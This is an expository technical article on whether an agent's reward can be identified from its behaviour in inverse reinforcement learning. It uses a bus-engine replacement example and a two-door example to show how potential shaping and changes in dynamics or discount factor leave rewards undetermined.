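# Identifying an agent's reward from its behavior in several environments

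## Inferring a reward from behavior, and why the environment matters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a numerical score for each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. IRL researchers call the observed agent the expert and assume that it acts to maximize some reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples from several fields, including a health economist who watches physicians choose treatments and wants to know how they weigh risk against benefit.

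Behavior in a single environment is rarely enough to identify an agent's reward, because many reward functions fit it equally well. Two of these functions can predict opposite behavior once the environment changes. Observing the same agent in different environments narrows the candidates, sometimes to a single reward up to an added constant.

### The parts of a decision problem

Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin, had to decide every month which of them should get a new engine. He could keep maintaining the old engine or pay the large one-time cost of replacing it. The economist John Rust studied his decisions in 1987, and the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* describe the case. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to define the terms that follow.

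Suppose an engine has two states, fresh and worn, and there are two actions, keep and replace. The transition law T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and action a. Here, keeping an engine always leads to a worn one the next month, and replacing it always leads to a fresh one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a cost of $100 next month weighs as much as a cost of $90 now. The states, actions, transition law and discount factor make up the environment, which is the decision problem without its reward.

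The reward r(s,a) attaches a number to each action in each state. Let a fresh engine cost nothing to run, a worn one cost 2 a month in repairs, and a replacement cost 3. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the manager can expect from state s onward under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards:

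Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where the expectation runs over next states drawn from the transition law.

The best policy here is to keep fresh engines and replace worn ones. Its values satisfy V(worn) = −3 + 0.9 V(fresh) and V(fresh) = 0.9 V(worn), so V(worn) = −3/0.19 ≈ −15.79 and V(fresh) ≈ −14.21. The four action values follow.

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
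| Fresh | Keep | 0 | Worn | −14.21 |
| Fresh | Replace | −3 | Fresh | −15.79 |
| Worn | Keep | −2 | Worn | −16.21 |
| Worn | Replace | −3 | Fresh | −15.79 |

Replacing a worn engine this month costs 1 more than repairing it, but replacement is still better by 0.42 because starting next month with a fresh engine is worth 1.42 more after discounting. The manager's choice therefore depends on the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows, but an observer sees only the choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

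### Strictly optimal and soft-optimal experts

A strictly optimal policy takes only actions with the highest action value, usually a single action in each state. If a manager following such a policy always replaces worn engines and never fresh ones, an observer learns which action is better in each state but not by how much. In the example, any replacement cost between 0 and 3.8 produces this behavior. Just above 3.8, the manager never replaces an engine.

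Most of the theorems on identifying a reward therefore assume a soft-optimal expert, one who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness of weight λ. The bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with the sum taken over actions. It is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. The value function now includes the bonuses still to come, and in each state the expert chooses the probabilities that maximize

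Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + λH.

Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, shows that Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) must be the same number for every action. Averaging that number over the policy gives back the expression being maximized, whose maximum is V(s). So Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) = V(s), or

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Every action now has some positive probability, and better actions are more likely. A large λ makes the action probabilities nearly equal, and as λ approaches zero, the policy approaches the strictly optimal one. With the rewards above and λ = 1, the soft-optimal manager replaces worn engines about 55% of the time and fresh ones about 14% of the time. With λ = 0.1, he replaces worn engines 98.5% of the time and almost never replaces fresh ones.

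The usefulness of the assumption shows when two actions a and b in the same state are compared:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

The frequencies measure how strongly the expert prefers one action to the other. A manager who replaces worn engines 80% of the time has an action-value gap of 1.39λ, and one who does so 99% of the time has a gap of 4.6λ. But the policy determines only the differences between action values, not their levels, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The scale of the differences also depends on λ, which the theory usually takes as known.

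Economists explain the same formula without assuming that the expert randomizes. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but part of the reward is a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not, such as whether a mechanic was free that week. Kang proves that the two accounts give the same action values and choice probabilities when λ = 1 and the shocks are independent, have mean zero and follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, with unit scale. No record of states and actions can then tell the accounts apart. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because it is unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a policy. The choice between the accounts does not affect identification of the reward, provided the formula holds.

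### From behavior to policy, and from policy to reward

Inferring a reward from a log of decisions involves two tasks. The first is to estimate the manager's policy and the transition law from the log. To estimate π(replace|worn), an observer counts the months in which the engine was worn and calculates the fraction in which the manager replaced it. As the record grows, this fraction converges to the true probability, provided every state keeps recurring. Similar counts recover the transition law. Soft optimality helps here too, because the manager occasionally tries every action in every state, so the record shows where each action leads. A strictly optimal manager never replaces a fresh engine, so his record doesn't show what would happen if he did.

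Once the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the transition law, the discount factor and λ, the second task is to infer which reward the expert was maximizing. This is the inverse problem proper. More data from the same environment cannot help with it, since the policy is already known, so Cao and colleagues keep the two tasks separate.

If the expert is strictly optimal, some absurd rewards fit its behavior. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else also fits. Assuming soft-optimality instead rules out the constant reward, unless the expert chooses all actions equally often. The reward is still not unique, because some changes to it leave the policy the same. One example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the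 state.

### Copying the expert or predicting the expert

An observer who only wants to reproduce the behavior can copy the policy without inferring a reward. This approach, called behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict the recorded actions from the recorded states. It does not assume that the expert was maximizing anything. The ambiguity of the reward is also harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because any reward that fits the behavior will lead back to the same policy.

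A copied policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose Zurcher's supplier switches to refurbished engines, half of which are worn by the month after installation. The reward is unchanged, with repairs costing 2 a month and a replacement costing 3. The copied policy still replaces every worn engine, which now gives V(worn) = −3/0.145 ≈ −20.69. Always repairing gives −2/0.1 = −20, so a strictly optimal manager would stop replacing engines. An observer who knew his reward could have predicted this, but one who had only copied his policy would have expected him to keep replacing them. Lowering the discount factor can also favor repairs: with the original engines, a manager with γ below 0.5 prefers repairing to replacing.

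Economists call this point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model built from the old rules will mislead anyone planning a new policy. For example, Rawat and Rust note that Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data contain almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate the owners' preferences, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

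Engineers want the reward for much the same reason. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL as a machine learning problem, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). But the recovered reward transfers only if it is the right one. Rawat and Rust give the example of an autonomous car whose reward is inferred from city driving. If the inferred reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and fail on rural roads, as a copied policy would. Todd and Wolpin (2006) provide evidence that the approach can work. They estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behavior. Their success depended on assumptions about the reward that were at least roughly correct,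 but that the control group's data could not have established.

### Origins of the question

Control theorists studied this question before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from the control law that minimizes it. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied Kalman's method to human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They assumed that a person steering a machine is optimizing something and tried to compute what it was. Their data were inconclusive, but they identified the central difficulty, which is that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. They therefore adopted Kalman's restrictions, which among other things limit the problem to linear systems and quadratic costs.

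Economists took up the question in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labor demand over time as an early dynamic case. Rust's study of bus engine replacement followed in 1987, and estimating preferences from sequences of choices became a field called structural estimation. Researchers in the field soon ran into the same ambiguity. They usually address it by fixing part of the reward in advance, for example by assuming that the payoff of one action in each state is known.

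In machine learning, Russell observed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Ng characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the size of this set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This makes the problem solvable by linear programming, but the selected reward is not guaranteed to be the expert's.

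Later methods replaced the strictly optimal expert with a soft-optimal one. The best known is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time. It brought to machine learning the choice formula that Rust had used for bus engines. It also let Cao and colleagues ask more precisely, in 2021, which features of the reward a soft-optimal expert's exact choice probabilities determine, and what a second environment would add.

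## What one environment leaves undetermined

An observer who knows a soft-optimal expert's policy exactly can write down every reward that fits it. The formula, which Cao and colleagues proved in 2021, follows from the choice rule π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The observer knows the left side. On the right, the unknown reward is mixed with the unknown value function, and any reward that fits must satisfy the equation with its own value function as V. The theorem adds the converse. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward fits the policy and has v as its value function:

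r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The policy therefore carries no information about the value function, and to choose a value function is to choose a reward.

### Why every choice of v works

Because the expert's action probabilities sum to 1, the choice rule implies that a reward's value function solves

V(s) = λ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)])/λ),

with the sum over actions. Insert the reward from the theorem and try V = v. The terms γ E[v(s′)] cancel, and the right side becomes λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s). So v is a solution.

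A second solution is impossible. Suppose V also solves the equation, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Inserting the reward again gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)]).

In the state where g is largest, the right side is at most exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same reasoning in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative, so g is zero everywhere and V = v. With this value function, the choice rule returns the observed policy.

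Very different rewards can fit the behavior of the soft-optimal bus manager with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Here are three.

| State | Action | Frequency | Actual reward | Reward with v = 0 | Reward with free repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Keep | 85.6% | 0 | −0.155 | 0 |
| Fresh | Replace | 14.4% | −3 | −1.941 | −1.2 |
| Worn | Keep | 44.7% | −2 | −0.806 | 0 |
| Worn | Replace | 55.3% | −3 | −0.592 | 0.8 |

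The actual reward corresponds to v(fresh) = −10.59 and v(worn) = −11.94. The last column corresponds to v(fresh) = 7.41 and v(worn) = 8.06. Under that reward, the manager pays nothing for repairs and earns 0.8 each time he replaces a worn engine. Anyone who knows buses would find this odd, but no record of his choices in this environment could rule it out.

### Counting the unknowns

A reward consists of |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in all. That leaves |S| free numbers, the values v(s). In the bus manager example, the observer has two frequencies from which to find four rewards, so two values remain free. With 100 states and 10 actions, the policy would provide 900 numbers for finding 1,000 rewards, leaving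 100 values free.

One of the |S| degrees of freedom is harmless, because raising v by c in every state adds the same constant, (1 − γ)c, to every reward, which never affects a choice. The other |S| − 1 can affect choices once the environment changes.

Economists who fix the reward of one action in each state supply exactly the missing |S| numbers. If the observer knows that a replacement costs 3 in either state, the equation for replacing a fresh engine is −3 = −1.941 + v(fresh) − 0.9 v(fresh), so v(fresh) = −10.59, and the rest of the actual reward follows. Setting the cost of keeping an engine to zero in both states produces the last column instead. Kang calls such an assumption a normalization, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behavior in the observed environment, but the assumption leads to the actual reward, up to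 a constant, only if the payoffs it fixes are right up to a constant.

The theorem also implies that any policy giving every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Behavior in one environment therefore cannot refute the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal.

### Potential shaping

Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ fit the same policy, with value functions v₁ and v₂. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the logarithm:

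r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = u(s) − γ E[u(s′)], where u = v₁ − v₂.

This is potential shaping with Φ = −u, averaged over the next state. Kang credits the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that in dynamic discrete choice models, rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ essentially only in this way.

Shaping does not change behavior because its terms cancel over time. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(s₀) if Φ is bounded. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to travel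 between two points does not depend on the path.

Potential shaping entered machine learning as a way to speed up training. Designers often add extra rewards to guide learning, but badly chosen ones can ruin the result. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper that introduced the method, describes a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under every transition law. They also proved that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some transition law and some reward.

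According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Evan Porteus established a result similar to the first half in 1975. The original converse required that nothing about the transition law be known in advance. Jenner and colleagues proved it for cases where some transitions are known to be impossible, provided that an agent could still have a choice between any two possible next states.

The invariance shown by Ng, Harada and Russell holds under every transition law because their shaping term depends on the next state that actually occurs. An observer who writes the reward as r(s,a) averages that term over the next states of the observed environment, and this average is wrong under a different transition law. Two such rewards that differ by shaping in one environment can therefore lead to different behavior in another, so observing the agent under a second transition law can distinguish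 them. If the reward may also depend on the next state, no change of transition law can distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, although a change of discount factor may.

Rewards that depend on the next state are undetermined in a further way. The expert's choices depend only on the average reward over next states, so a change to the rewards that preserves this average does not affect the expert's behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call such a change S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, if the supplier's refurbished engines are worn half the time by the next month, the manager would act the same whether a replacement cost 3 in every case, or 1 when the engine is still fresh and 5 when it is worn. The reward for an impossible transition can be any number, because it does not enter the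 average.

### A reward made from the policy alone

Setting v = 0 gives the simplest reward that fits, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). It is close to zero for actions the expert nearly always takes and strongly negative for rare ones, so it pays the expert for doing whatever the observer saw it do. If an agent with this reward chooses probabilities p(a) in some state, its immediate reward plus the bonus for randomness is

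λ Σ p(a) log π(a|s) − λ Σ p(a) log p(a) = −λ Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a|s)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from π. It is never negative and equals zero only when p = π. The agent therefore does best by reproducing the observed policy, which earns zero in every state.

Under the v = 0 reward, no state is worth more than another, so the future does not affect the agent's choices. The actual manager often replaces a worn engine because starting next month with a fresh one is valuable. Under this reward, he replaces it because replacing is slightly less unpleasant than keeping it.

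Shaping the actual reward with its own value function, Φ = V, gives the same reward. Klassen notes that this potential would make learning easy, because the value of every state becomes zero. This helps a designer, since the reward now contains the results of all the planning, but it doesn't help an observer separate immediate rewards from future ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting a reward of this form by a standard IRL method is the same optimization problem as fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, which is behavioral cloning. The resulting reward therefore contains nothing that a copy of the policy lacks.

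Some methods choose a value function implicitly. Cao and colleagues observe that in a common maximum entropy model, action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the reward. This amounts to assuming that the value function is constant, meaning that the expert ignores the future.

### Regularizers other than entropy

Entropy is one of many functions that can make an expert spread its choices. A more general expert chooses the probabilities that maximize

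Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Ω(π),

where the regularizer Ω is a strongly convex function that penalizes concentrated policies. The entropy bonus is the case Ω = −λH. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that Q(s,a) − ∂Ω/∂π(a|s) is the same for every action, as long as all of them have positive probability. As with entropy, the frequencies determine only the differences between action values.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the single-environment theorem to experts of this kind. It replaces λ log π with another function of the observed policy and keeps v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] unchanged. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already derived the replacement term for a class of regularizers. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a variant that uses prior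 knowledge of the expert by penalizing departures from a reference policy π₀. The term is then λ log(π/π₀), so only departures from the reference count as evidence of preference.

The recovered reward can change considerably with the choice of regularizer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers the Tsallis entropy of order ½, which is 2(Σ √π(a|s) − 1), alongside the usual Shannon entropy. With a bonus of weight τ on the Tsallis entropy, the action-value gap between two actions a and b is τ(1/√π(b|s) − 1/√π(a|s)). If a manager replaces worn engines 80% of the time, the gap between replacing and not replacing is 1.12τ. At 99%, it is 9.0τ, which is eight times as large, whereas under Shannon entropy it would be only 3.3 times as large. Behavior in one environment cannot determine which regularizer is right, because each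 can explain any policy that gives every action positive probability.

Randomness alone is not enough for these results. An ε-greedy expert takes the best action except on a fixed share of moves, which it chooses at random. That share is the same whether the alternatives are slightly worse or disastrous, so the expert's action frequencies reveal no more than a strictly optimal expert's choices do.

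### Strictly optimal experts

Suppose a strictly optimal manager always keeps fresh engines and always replaces worn ones. To make the problem easier, assume the observer knows that fresh engines cost nothing to run and that a replacement costs the same amount k in both states. The unknowns are k and the monthly repair cost m.

Under the observed policy, V(worn) = −k/0.19. Replacing a worn engine is optimal if V(worn) ≥ −m + 0.9 V(worn), which simplifies to k ≤ 1.9m. Keeping a fresh engine is optimal if k ≥ 0. All pairs with 0 ≤ k ≤ 1.9m therefore fit the observed policy. These include the actual costs, m = 2 and k = 3, but also m = 2 and k = 0.01, or m = 200 and k = 300. Given the same prior knowledge and λ = 1, only m = 2 and k = 3 fit the soft-optimal manager's two frequencies.

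The general condition comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on it. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P_a the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π the same matrix under the observed policy, and I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

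(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the values of the states under the policy. The inequality thus requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

Each inequality is linear in R, so with upper and lower limits on the rewards, the feasible reward set is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. The all-zero reward satisfies every inequality with equality, so if the limits allow zero, it belongs to the polytope whatever the expert does. For a soft-optimal expert, the feasible rewards instead form a flat space of |S| dimensions, which usually excludes the all-zero reward.

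### Two kinds of unidentifiability

To determine which rewards in the polytope are really different, Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition law and discount factor. They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, and the multiple only changes the units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

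Amin and Singh use the term "representational unidentifiability" for ambiguity about a reward's scale and additive constant, which no set of experiments can remove. They include the all-zero reward in this category because no number of environments can rule it out. They therefore require a method to identify the reward only when the true reward is not constant.

Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity between rewards that are not equivalent. By definition, two such rewards have different optimal policies in some environment, so observing the expert there can remove the ambiguity. In the manager's wedge, moving outward along a straight line from the tip changes only the reward's scale. The experimental ambiguity is in the ratio k/m, which can be anything from 0 to 1.9.

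Amin and Singh illustrate the distinction with an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path. The agent's behavior in the first layout of walls is consistent with both. In another layout, the agent prefers y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most 4. This shows that y is rewarding and limits how large or small its reward can be relative to that of x.

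They also measured the error in the inferred reward on 10 × 10 grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. For each of 100 random mazes, they inferred the reward from the agent's full policy in that maze alone, using Ng and Russell's heuristic with several settings. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the inferred value of some square was off by more than 5 on average, half the largest reward.

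For a soft-optimal expert, doubling the reward doubles the gaps between action values and changes how often the expert takes each action, so the observer can identify the scale if λ is known. Only the constant is representational, and the other |S| − 1 free numbers are experimental, as long as the reward does not depend on the next state. If λ is unknown, the observer can at best recover r/λ, so the scale is ambiguous again.

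### States the expert never reaches

The results so far assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who sees only the path an expert takes, and so knows the expert's policy only in the states on that path. A reward then fits if it has an optimal policy that matches the observed actions in those states, whatever that policy does elsewhere. The feasible reward set is therefore at least as large as when the observer knows the full policy.

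A soft-optimal expert has some chance of taking every action, so it can reach any state that the transition law makes accessible from its starting point. We can't infer the rewards of inaccessible states from its behavior. Suppose engines can also crack, but the manager's current engine model never does. His record would look the same whether running a cracked engine cost 2 a month or 2,000.

In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a version of the theorem for problems with a fixed number of steps. It covers this case and also allows continuous states and actions, such as an engine's exact mileage. Two rewards lead the soft-optimal expert to produce the same distribution of paths exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a function that is zero wherever the expert goes. The function may be nonzero on sets of states and actions that the expert reaches with probability zero.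 This exception is necessary because a continuous mileage hits any exact figure with probability zero, so the reward at that figure can be anything.

All soft-optimal policies in a given environment miss the same sets, so the second part is harmless until the environment changes, as it would if the company bought engines that do crack.

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as repair costs and replacement costs, the theorem can also be used to find the changes to the weights that don't affect the expert's behavior. These changes form the null space of the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights, and this null space is the same for all weights. Before seeing the expert act, an observer who knows the environment and the features can therefore compute which combinations of weights the expert's behavior will not reveal.

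## How rewards that agree in one environment diverge in another

An example smaller than the bus manager's shows how two rewards can fit the same behavior in one environment but predict different behavior in another. An agent starts in a state S with two buttons. The left button sends it to room L and the right button to room R. Neither room has an exit, and the only action inside is to wait. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1, so the log-odds of pressing left, log(π(left)/π(right)), equal the action value of the left button minus that of the right button.

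Reward A gives 1 for each step the agent waits in L and 0 otherwise. Waiting there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so pressing left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pressing right is worth 0. Reward B gives 9 for pressing left in S and 0 otherwise, so pressing left is again worth 9 and pressing right is worth 0. Under both rewards, the log-odds of pressing left are 9, and the agent presses right about once in 8,100 trials.

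B is simply A with potential shaping, using Φ(L) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Left | L | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| S | Right | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | Wait | L | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| R | Wait | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the doors are swapped, left leads to R and right leads to L. Under A, pressing right is now worth 9 and pressing left is worth 0, so the log-odds of pressing left fall to −9. Under B they are still 9. If A is the true reward, an agent that strictly optimizes B presses left, ends up in R and earns nothing, when it could have earned a total of 9.

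### The reward that never predicts a change

The reward λ log π, which comes from setting v = 0 in the single-environment theorem, goes further than B. Here it charges about 0.0001 for pressing left, charges about 9.0001 for pressing right, and pays nothing for waiting. To see what it predicts in a new environment with transition law T′ and discount factor γ′, insert it into the equation for the value function:

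V(s) = λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(γ′ E′[V(s′)]/λ),

where E′ is the expectation under T′. The probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, so V = 0 solves the equation, and the argument that ruled out a second solution in the original environment works here too. If every state has value zero, the choice rule returns π. Neither T′ nor γ′ has any effect on the result. As long as the states, the actions and λ stay the same, this reward predicts the old action probabilities everywhere.

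If a proposed reward predicts that the expert will behave the same way after the environment changes, one environment where the expert behaves differently is enough to refute it. Unchanged behavior would not confirm it, because the change may not have affected anything the expert wants.

B also predicted no change when the doors were swapped, but it is not just a copy of the policy. If the right-hand door instead revolves and returns the agent to S, pressing right under B only delays the reward of 9, and the agent presses left just 61% of the time. Under λ log π, it still presses right only once in 8,100 trials. Reward A also gives 61%. A and B agree because the revolving door does not change the chance that either button leads to L, the only state with a nonzero potential.

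### Two ways of writing the same shaping

B is a shaped version of A, but it fails when the doors are swapped. The shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless under every transition law depends on the next state, whereas B depends only on the state and the action.

Applied to A, the shaping term adds 9 when the agent enters L from S, whichever button it pressed. After the swap, pressing the right button earns this 9, and the shaped reward agrees with A. Reward B gives 9 for pressing left, which leads to L only when the doors are in their original positions. In the original environment, pressing left and entering L are the same event, so no observation there can distinguish the shaped reward from B.

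In general, folding the old law's expected next potential into a reward on (s,a) gives

r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

with the expectation under the old law T. Under a new law T′, harmless shaping would need the expectation under T′. The folded reward therefore equals a harmless one plus an error,

γ(E[Φ(s′)] − E′[Φ(s′)]).

In the example, the error is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 for the left button and 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9 for the right one. Together they move the log-odds by 18, from A's −9 to B's 9.

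The same calculation covers every reward on (s,a) that fits the expert, since all of them are shaped versions of A. Let d = Φ(L) − Φ(R). Each of these rewards gives log-odds of 9 with the original doors and −9 + 1.8d with the doors swapped. After the swap, the prediction matches A's when d = 0 and B's when d = 10, and the agent is indifferent between the buttons when d = 5. Since d can be any number, the observed behavior does not limit what the agent might do after the swap.

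*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) makes the same point about adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network trained to tell the expert's behavior from a learner's. The paper constructs shaped rewards on (s,a) from the transition function of a deterministic environment, and these rewards no longer match the transitions once the dynamics change. A reward is called disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in a given set. B is not disentangled for a set that includes both positions of the doors.

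*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a way to make learned rewards easier to read by searching over potentials for a simpler, equivalent reward. It treats rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent even when the dynamics change, which is correct for rewards written on transitions as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Two reward functions can also agree under every transition law without differing by shaping or scaling. For example, a world might have two states, s₁ and s₂, and give a nonzero reward only for action a₁ in s₁. One reward function gives 1 if the agent then stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and the other gives 0.5 and 1, respectively. Under any law, both rank policies by how much they use a₁ in s₁, because the expected reward for that action is always positive. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points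 out this exception. It is consistent with the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved, which requires only that a term other than shaping change the optimal policies for some reward function.

### Changing the discount factor

Even when shaping is defined on transitions, it can change the optimal policy if the discount factor changes from γ to γ′. Shaping that preserves the optimal policy under γ′ would add γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a reward shaped with γ has an error of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) on every transition.

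If the doors return to their original positions and the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, waiting in L is worth 2 under A and pressing left is worth 1, so the agent presses left 73% of the time. Under B, the log-odds of pressing left are still 9. The agent prefers left under both rewards, but more strongly under B.

Other shaped versions of A favor the opposite button. With Φ(L) = −10, pressing left gives a reward of −9 and each step in L gives 2. At γ = 0.9, pressing left has the same advantage as before, −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9. At γ = 0.5, its advantage is −9 + 0.5 × 4 = −7, so the agent almost always presses right.

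The change in the discount factor can be much smaller. With Φ(L) = −100, the fee is 90 and each step in L gives a reward of 11. At γ = 0.9 the left button is again worth 9 more than the right. At γ = 0.89 it is worth 1 less (−90 + 0.89 × 100 = −1), whereas under A it is still worth about 8.1 more.

Shaping adds rewards that cancel out under the agent's own discount factor. If γ = 0.9, gaining 9 now and losing 10 one step later has no net value, so adding this exchange to the reward doesn't change the agent's choices, however large the amounts are, provided their ratio stays the same. Under a different discount factor the amounts no longer cancel, and if they are large enough, the difference outweighs everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent can go to its destination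 directly or through an intermediate state. Shaping adds γX for entering the intermediate state and subtracts X for leaving it. Under a new discount factor γ′, this adds (γ − γ′)X to the value of the detour, and a suitable X makes the agent switch routes.

### How large the disagreement can be

The rewards can disagree even more if they may depend on the next state. S′-redistribution can then also change the reward, and it preserves the average reward only under the original environment's transition probabilities.

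Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward R₁, old law T, new law T′, and function f(s,a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under T, and whose expected value under T′ equals f(s,a) wherever the two laws differ. R₂ therefore fits the expert's behavior perfectly in the old environment, but its expected reward for those states and actions in the new one can be anything.

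The proof uses two linear equations. For a given state and action, the rewards R₂(s,a,s′) form a list with one number per next state. The list's average under T must equal R₁'s average under T, and its average under T′ must equal f(s,a). These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

Suppose the left button leads to L 90% of the time and to R 10% of the time, and that in a new environment these probabilities are 89% and 11%. Adding −10 to the reward for reaching L by the left button and 90 to the reward for reaching R by it changes the button's expected reward by −9 + 9 = 0 in the old environment and by −8.9 + 9.9 = 1 in the new one. Multiplying both additions by 100 or −100 makes the change in the new environment 100 or −100, while the change in the old one remains 0.

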